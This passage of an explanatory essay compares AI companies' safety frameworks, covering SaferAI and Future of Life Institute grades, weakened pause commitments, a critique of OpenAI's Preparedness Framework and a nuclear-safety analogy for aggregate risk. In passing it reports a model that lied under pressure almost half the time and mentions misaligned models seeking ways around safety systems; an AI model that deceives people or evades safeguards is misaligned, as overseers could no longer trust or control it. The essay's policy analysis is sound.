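| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
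| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 5% |

OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. xAI's average is twice Cohere's, but the two would tie for last place because xAI's framework contained so little on safeguards and security.

An average is easier to defend in SaferAI's grades than in a release decision, because a company's grade doesn't make anyone safer or less safe, and readers may reasonably want to know how good a framework is overall. SaferAI published its scores and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers who dislike its weights can apply their own.

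Outsiders can't fully check how the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were reached, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Seven expert reviewers grade each area holistically, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the areas. Anthropic's overall C+, for example, includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

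The index is a more recent check, because SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators to grade newer versions of several frameworks, including Anthropic's. They gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. According to the institute, SaferAI also updated its own ranking in July 2026.

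### When companies weaken their frameworks

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both lost marks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications, and replaced "would" with "may" in several other places.

A number in a threshold gives outsiders something to measure against. Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains a factor of two, so when METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, readers could see how close the company was to the threshold. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI progress, but version 3.0 removed the number and referred only to "historical rates".

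Neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether it became less careful. SaferAI doesn't assume that either did. They may have learned that an old commitment was badly designed, or may have shortened the public text without changing anything internally. SaferAI contrasts this with Anthropic, which published long arguments for giving up its promise to pause. Those arguments made the decision easier to criticise, but they didn't make the new policy stricter.

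The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But the earlier promises weren't especially firm. SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short.

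### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance theory to study what version 2 of the framework obliges anyone to do. The theory explains how an object makes some actions easier and others harder. An object can discourage an action, as a speed bump discourages speeding, or prevent it, as a locked gate prevents entry.

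They applied the same idea to the framework, asking whether each relevant passage allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action by OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group or its board's safety committee. Only passages that demand or refuse an action are binding.

They reached three main findings:

- **Evaluation.** The framework requests evaluation for three of the 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalogue from MIT and research into another three. It merely allows evaluation of the other 18, and it demands evaluation of none.
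- **Medium capabilities.** By dropping the medium level, OpenAI encourages the release of models that would have been rated medium.
- **Leadership.** The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations and release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The only outright refusal in their tables concerns the advisory group, which cannot block a decision by leadership.

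The third finding is the strongest, and it also applies to any aggregation rule. If one person can override the result, the rule doesn't guarantee that a dangerous model will stay unreleased. OpenAI's 2023 highest-category rule had this weakness.

The other two findings are less convincing. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't require anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Every written policy would fail that test, so the test can't distinguish a strict policy from a lenient one. The catalogue of 24 risks includes environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, which a company could sensibly cover in other policies. o1, their example of a medium-rated release, came out under the 2023 framework, which already allowed such releases.

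One of their supporting claims is also out of date. They write that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead the board committee that oversees his decisions, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, but he left it in September 2024.

Since January 2026, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This allows the state to enforce any firm duties in OpenAI's framework. It doesn't limit leadership's power to decide alone, because the framework grants that power, so a chief executive who ignored the advisory group would still be acting within the policy.

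### How nuclear safety limits total risk

The British limit for nuclear plants, a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for a member of the public, applies to the plant as a whole, so an operator can't meet it by showing that each possible fault is acceptable on its own. Engineers trace accident sequences, each starting with an event such as a broken pipe and continuing through the failure of the safeguards. They multiply the probabilities within each sequence and add the results.

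With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Starting event | Chance per year | Chance that safeguards fail and the person dies | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pipe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss of power | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Total | | | 11 in 100,000 |

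Each of the four sequences is well below the limit of 10 in 100,000, but their combined risk exceeds it. A regulator who looked at each sequence separately, as AI developers mostly look at their risk categories, would have let the plant run.

The arithmetic doesn't decide every case. It rules out the plants with the highest risk, but a British plant with a risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. People argue about how far that is, because it is a matter of judgement.

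AI developers can't simply copy this method. Nuclear engineers know a good deal about how often pumps and valves fail, whereas harm from AI can come from attackers, and perhaps misaligned models, looking for ways around the safety system. Koessler and colleagues add that AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes it harder to list the ways it could cause harm. Because risk estimates are still so unreliable, they want a risk threshold to be only one consideration among several, and would give it more weight if the estimates improved.

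The advice that AI developers use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds has a precedent in the United States, where nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate. If developers followed this advice, an error in a risk estimate would do less damage, because staff would have time to discuss the estimate before a particular release depended on it.

AI developers set their own risk limits, whereas in nuclear power the regulator sets them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because setting a limit means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and how to treat uncertainty.

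A limit on the risk from each AI model would do less to limit a person's total risk than a limit on the risk from each nuclear plant. Most people live near at most one nuclear plant, and distant plants add little to their risk. But everyone is exposed to a pandemic, whichever model helped to start it. If ten models each carried a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of causing one, the combined yearly risk would be about one in 1,000.

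### Arguments for and against a stated rule

The best argument for a stated rule is that outsiders can check it. But a reader could apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer if the company had rated biological risk too low, and there are few independent checks on the ratings. In SaferAI's study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

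A stated rule also helps a company resist accepting more risk when a model is finished and every week of delay costs money. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit makes people more likely to act on the risk estimates. Companies can loosen the limit instead, as the many weakened promises show, but they have to do it in writing, so readers can compare the two versions. To make such changes harder, a company could promise that any looser rule will apply only to models it has not yet trained.

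The third argument, that a rule exposes accumulated risk, holds only for rules that count or add up the risks, so it does not apply to the highest-category rule or to separate gates.

Critics of explicit rules are right to worry about false precision when a rule depends on probabilities. A company that calculates a total risk of 1.8% and compares it with a limit of 2% is pretending to know more than it does. A rule against three medium ratings is crude, and a company would struggle to explain why it chose three rather than two, but the rule does not depend on probabilities and anyone can follow it.

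SaferAI's results fit this distinction. The best practices it found added up to 75% in governance but only 39% in analysing risks. SaferAI suggests that good governance methods already exist but companies haven't adopted them, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. A company could therefore adopt a counting rule now and wait to add up probabilities until someone has worked out how to estimate them.

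No formula captures every interaction between risks. This objection is a strong reason to keep human judgement, but a much weaker reason to let staff release a model that the rule would block. If the rule is only a minimum requirement for release, staff who notice a dangerous combination of risks can still hold back a model that meets it. However, the rule will sometimes block a safe model, and the company will then have to wait or amend the rule in public.

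The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. If an assessor multiplies three probabilities and gets a risk of 1.3%, the model fails a 1% limit. If the assessor then lowers each probability by a tenth of its value, the risk falls to about 0.95% (1.3% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the model passes. Because the true values are so uncertain, nobody could easily show that any of the three changes was dishonest.

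Under a highest-category rule, if Model D's high rating in biology alone prevents its release, everyone who wants the release has a reason to question that one rating. Under holistic judgement, they have less to gain from changing it, but only because the decision-makers could release the model anyway. Both arrangements need someone outside the product team to do the rating. An independent rater would help the highest-category rule more, because under that rule the rating determines the decision.

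On balance, there is a good case for a simple rule based on ratings or counts, with decision-makers free to use their judgement to make the decision stricter. The case for a single number is weak for now. People who trust a company's decision-makers more than its tests will disagree, and they might be right about a company with poor tests and careful leaders, but outsiders have no good way of knowing which companies those are.

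### Having a rule, having a strict one and keeping to it

A company can have a clear rule that permits almost anything, or a strict rule that it ignores. The cases so far include several combinations:

| Rule | How strict it was | Whether the company kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's 2025 limit on dishonesty | Lenient: a model could lie under pressure almost half the time | No, in the case of Grok Code Fast 1 |
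| OpenAI's highest-category rule | Stricter: no release above medium after safeguards | Yes, for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, though none was rated above medium |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Strict: a pause if safeguards were not ready for the next safety level | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 |

xAI had the clearest rule of the three and the worst record of keeping it. Its excuse was that Grok Code Fast 1 was a coding model. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for such models, because people use them as agents that act on their own. The exception therefore covered a case in which the limit mattered more than usual.

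Anthropic's promise has a different weakness, because the company could remove it. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it kept the promise. A strict rule holds a company back more than a lenient one does, so the company has more reason to drop it when competition increases.

Companies can act cautiously without a stated rule, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But an outsider who had read OpenAI's framework couldn't have predicted that decision, and can't count on the company to do the same with the next model.
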